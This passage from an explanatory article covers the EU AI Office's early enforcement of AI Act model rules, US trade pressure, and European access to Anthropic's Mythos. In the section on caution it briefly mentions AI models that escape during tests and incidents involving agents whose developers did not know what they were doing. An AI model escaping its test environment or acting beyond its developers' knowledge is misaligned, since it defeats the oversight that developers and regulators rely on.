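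In early December, Bloomberg cited anonymous sources as saying that the Commission planned to open formal proceedings against both companies that month, or possibly in January. A Commission spokesperson confirmed only that officials had sent requests for information and were assessing the replies. In October, Punto Informatico had run a headline announcing an investigation, but the article described only requests for information. By early December, the Commission had not announced a formal proceeding, an evaluation under Article 92 or a fine under the Act's rules for models.

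### How long would a case take?

The closest precedent is the Commission's enforcement of the Digital Services Act, the EU's law on online platforms. The largest platforms had to comply from August 2023, and the Commission opened proceedings against X, formerly Twitter, that December. Christoph notes that none of the early cases led to a fine within the first year, though he believes they persuaded platforms to take the law more seriously. X received its first fine, €120m, in December 2025.

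If a case against OpenAI began in January 2027 and took the same two years, the Commission would fine the company around the start of 2029, long after OpenAI had replaced the models involved. A fine that late could still deter other developers, but to protect people from those models, the Commission would have to use its power to restrict sales.

Another difficulty is that the break-ins the two companies disclosed in July took place before Article 101 applied, and European law generally forbids retroactive penalties. The Commission would probably need to show a failure that continued after 2 August, such as a risk assessment the developer had not corrected. That may be why it asked what the companies had changed since the summer.

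### Forty people and sixty advisers

The Next Web's *Europe gets its AI enforcement powers on Sunday* reported that the unit evaluating the most advanced models had 36 staff. According to Agence Europe, Virkkunen said in reply to a question in the European Parliament that the AI Office had over 140 staff, more than 40 of them in its AI safety unit. The two counts may come from different dates or include different jobs, but either way about 40 people supervise some of the world's richest companies.

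Five members of the European Parliament warned the Commission in May that the office's resources did not match its tasks. Christoph cites a report by the think tank Pour Demain that recommended at least 160 staff to supervise general-purpose models by 2030. He also notes that the team enforcing the Digital Services Act was larger and had years of experience from competition cases.

The office has outside help from a scientific panel of 60 independent experts and a lead scientific adviser, Alessandro Abate of Oxford University, according to The Brussels Times' *EU's landmark AI Act imposes sweeping controls on tech giants*. It has also opened channels for complaints, including from companies that build products on other developers' models, and for whistleblowers, who could save officials months of reading by reporting a skipped test.

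Hiring outside evaluators is harder, because few people know how to test a frontier model and many of those who do have worked for developers. The procedural regulation requires the Commission to consider any contracts an expert has had with a provider in at least the previous 12 months. The rule is sensible, but it shrinks an already small pool of candidates.

The AI Office therefore gets most of its information from what developers choose to write. Uuk describes an open letter in which Pour Demain and other organisations ask the EU to build the capacity to verify developers' claims about matters such as compute use and test results. The best argument for doing so is that even an honest company can't report an incident it hasn't noticed. Virkkunen herself told journalists in Lisbon that companies sometimes don't know what their own agents are doing, and that the Commission had learned of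 some incidents from the press.

Officials would learn more from an evaluation under Article 92. Forty people could not thoroughly test every new version from every provider, but they could choose one model a year, hire specialists and repeat the developer's most important tests. If the results differed widely from the Model Report, other developers would have reason to check their own reports.

### What the Omnibus delayed

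The EU relaxed other parts of the AI Act as the AI Office gained its powers. The Digital Omnibus, a package of amendments that the Commission proposed in November 2025, took effect in July 2026. It delayed the rules for most high-risk uses until December 2027, and for high-risk systems that are part of regulated products, such as medical devices, until August 2028.

The Omnibus kept the duties of general-purpose model providers and the date when the Commission could begin enforcing them. The official text of Articles 91 to 93 marks no changes made by the package.

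The package also gave the AI Office sole responsibility for AI systems built on their maker's own models, and for those built into very large online platforms and search engines. According to Mondaq, officials can inspect a company's premises and interview people when they investigate such systems. Articles 91 to 93 provide no equivalent inspection power for models. ChatGPT runs on OpenAI's own models, so officials might be able to inspect OpenAI's Dublin office when investigating the chatbot but have to request information in writing about the underlying model.

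The delay suggests that European governments will give way when companies at home complain about costs. The rules they kept on schedule apply mostly to foreign companies. This may make the model rules easier to defend in Europe, but it also makes them easier for Washington to call unfair.

### Tariffs and fines

Trump has accused the EU of using its technology laws to target American companies, and Bloomberg warned that formal cases against OpenAI and Anthropic could raise tensions further. In April 2025, the White House called fines on Apple and Meta under the Digital Markets Act "economic extortion". In September 2025, after the Commission fined Google €2.95bn in a competition case about advertising technology, Trump threatened a trade investigation that could lead to tariffs. That December, his trade representative named European service companies, including Mistral, that could face fees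 or restrictions in return.

Trade threats work because tariffs and fines fall on different people. A $600m fine would fall on one American developer. The EU exports goods worth roughly €500bn a year to the United States, so if trade stayed the same, a one-percentage-point tariff would cost exporters and their American customers about €5bn a year. A German carmaker with no interest in AI would then have a strong reason to ask its government to restrain the AI Office.

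Such threats have not stopped the Commission so far. It fined Google and X despite them, and sent its first requests for information under the AI Act within weeks of gaining the power to do so. But these requests are easy to make and mostly confidential. The Commission will face more pressure if it has to decide whether to fine an American company or remove its model from sale. The procedure allows officials to give way quietly by settling a case with commitments or taking longer over it.

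### The long wait for Mythos

Anthropic previewed its Mythos model in April 2026. Because the model was so good at finding weaknesses in software, Anthropic gave it only to selected institutions, almost all of them American. This was meant to let them repair their systems before criminals found the same flaws. European officials wanted access for ENISA, the EU's cybersecurity agency.

Pulcini reports in *Enisa e Anthropic negoziano ancora accesso a Mythos AI* that Anthropic offered the Commission access on 31 May, but the two sides still had to agree on terms. In June the company released Mythos 5 to a small group of partners and Fable 5, a version with more safeguards, to the public.

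On 12 June, the White House restricted foreign access to two Anthropic models, Mythos and Fable. Anthropic announced that it had cut access to both to comply with a national security order, as The Star's *EU tech chief says Europe 'not a security risk'* (2026) reported. For Europe, the order worked like an export control. Virkkunen replied that Europe was "an economic opportunity, not a security risk". Washington later eased the restrictions, but foreign institutions still didn't know whether they would get Mythos.

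The Commission published a plan for AI and cybersecurity on 7 July. Bertuzzi (2026), in *Brussels pitches AI cybersecurity plan amid dependence on US models*, described it as mostly recommendations that relied on negotiated access to American models. Bloomberg's *Anthropic gives EU access to Mythos months after model's release* (2026) reported that ENISA received Mythos 5 in September, more than three months after Anthropic's offer. ENISA did not get the newer Mythos 5.1, and neither did Britain's AI institute, which had been among the first foreign bodies to test the original model.

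ENISA already had access to OpenAI's latest models, including GPT-6 Astra, according to Boursorama's *L'UE peut enfin accéder à Mythos*. The delay was therefore due partly to Anthropic's own caution and the terms of access, and partly to the American restrictions.

The AI Office's new powers might not have shortened the wait. Its right to examine models applies to those on the European market, and it is unclear whether Anthropic had placed Mythos on that market by giving it to a few partners. Even after 2 August, the Commission attributed its success to "constructive engagement", and the model went to ENISA, which looks for vulnerabilities in European software rather than checking whether a developer has complied with the law.

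### What is market access worth if Washington can stop the sale?

In June, the American government had already stopped Anthropic from offering Fable to Europeans, so a European threat to ban the model would have had no effect until the Americans reversed that decision.

For ordinary commercial models, the risk that a developer's own government will block its European sales has little effect on whether it complies with European rules. The invented developer earns $4bn a year in Europe, and complying costs it $70m, made up of fixed costs and a loss of 0.5% of its European revenue. If it expected its government to block European sales for half of every year, it would still earn $2bn there and would still comply. The government would have to block nearly all of those sales to change that decision.

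The problem is more serious for the most dangerous models, the main target of the systemic risk rules, because a developer's home government is most likely to keep these from foreigners. Europeans may then have no access to the model, no right to examine it and no protection if a criminal steals it. They also want to use such models to find flaws in their own software before attackers do, and a regulator that is asking a company for access is in a poor position to threaten it.

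A developer could also receive contradictory orders. Suppose the AI Office asks an American company for a model's weights, and the US government forbids the company to give them to foreigners. The company could be prosecuted at home, where its executives live, if it hands over the weights, or be fined and lose the right to sell the model in Europe if it refuses. Most American companies would probably obey the US government. The EU and the US could avoid the conflict by letting European officials test the model on the company's computers in the United States, since the procedural regulation allows access without a copy of the weights.

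China could restrict its developers in the same way. Its open models would also be hard to withdraw. In July the Chinese company Moonshot released Kimi K3, whose weights anyone can download. If the Commission ordered Moonshot to withdraw the model, European businesses might stop using it, but the copies already downloaded would remain. The Commission would also have little to seize if Moonshot had no money or property in Europe.

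Some European politicians conclude that the EU needs its own developers. Sergey Lagodinsky, a German member of the European Parliament, told The Next Web that Europe lacks the capital to finance alternatives. In June the Commission proposed favouring European companies in the most sensitive public contracts for cloud computing and AI. A European frontier developer could not put Washington's orders ahead of the EU's. But building one would take years, and European governments might be more lenient with it than with an American company.

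### Early punishment or patience?

Christoph argues that the AI Office's first actions will determine whether developers treat the Code of Practice as a real obligation or a gesture. The hypothetical developer had a financial reason to follow the rule everywhere only if it put the chance of the maximum fine at one in four or higher. Few companies would estimate the chance that high if the AI Office spent a year sending polite letters and fined no one.

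Supporters of firm enforcement can also point to the summer's break-ins. Chloé Touzet of SaferAI, a non-profit, said of the attack on Hugging Face that "we got lucky this time". The open letter calls on the Commission to use every power it has, including evaluations, fines and removal from the market. If the Commission waits until a model has done serious damage, it will be punishing companies under a rule meant to prevent that damage.

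There are also good arguments for caution. The Commission is unsure of its legal ground on models that escape during tests, and the Court of Justice can cancel its fines. If the Commission lost its first big case, the court might narrow the Act for every later one. Starting with OpenAI and Anthropic would also mean pursuing two companies that disclosed their own incidents. Other developers, which Virkkunen says have also had incidents, might conclude that it's safer to investigate and report less. The Act punishes companies that conceal serious incidents, but only if someone discovers the concealment.

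A provider in a dispute with Brussels might also keep its next model out of Europe, and an angry American government might encourage it to. If a small office spent its first two years on one lawsuit, it would have fewer people to supervise other providers.

The arguments for caution are strongest against a large early fine for the July incidents and weaker against evaluations. The AI Office could examine a model that is plainly on sale in Europe, where nobody disputes that the Act applies, and ask the developer to correct any problems it finds. If the developer agreed, the Commission could make the promise binding within months. If the developer refused, the Commission would have a better case for a fine than one based on a contested reading of the testing exemption. It would also make sense to treat a company that reports an incident promptly more leniently than one whose incident is revealed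 by a journalist.

### A pact or a board

The EU also renewed its push for a global agreement on AI after Democrats won both houses of Congress in November, according to a Financial Times report that Uuk summarises. Virkkunen said the Commission was pursuing the idea through the G7, the G20 and the United Nations, and that incidents like the Hugging Face attack often cross borders. Commission President Ursula von der Leyen hoped to discuss global rules with Congress but expected this to take time.

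A pact could solve the problem of contradictory orders, because the United States could agree to let European evaluators examine certain models before release. But the EU has not persuaded Trump to agree to one, and Congress can't negotiate a treaty without him. In July, 29 countries signed up to China's own project, the World Artificial Intelligence Cooperation Organization, which The Next Web said offered few specifics.

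Governments could start more modestly by agreeing on shared tests. The EU, the United States, Britain, Japan and South Korea already belong to an international network that is developing common methods for evaluating advanced models. If two countries trust the same test, a developer doesn't have to repeat it, and a regulator denied access to a model could still see the results from an ally it trusts. However, the network can't force developers to take part.

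Canada has proposed a Technology Stability Board for AI, and the open letter asks European leaders to support it. The name recalls the Financial Stability Board, which the G20 countries set up in 2009 after the financial crisis and which Canada's Mark Carney chaired before he entered politics. Through that board, finance ministries, central banks and regulators look for risks and agree on standards, which each country then applies to its own banks. An AI board that worked the same way would have no power to fine OpenAI or to release Mythos 5.1 to ENISA. It could give American officials a reason to examine the model on Europe's behalf, if their government wanted them to.
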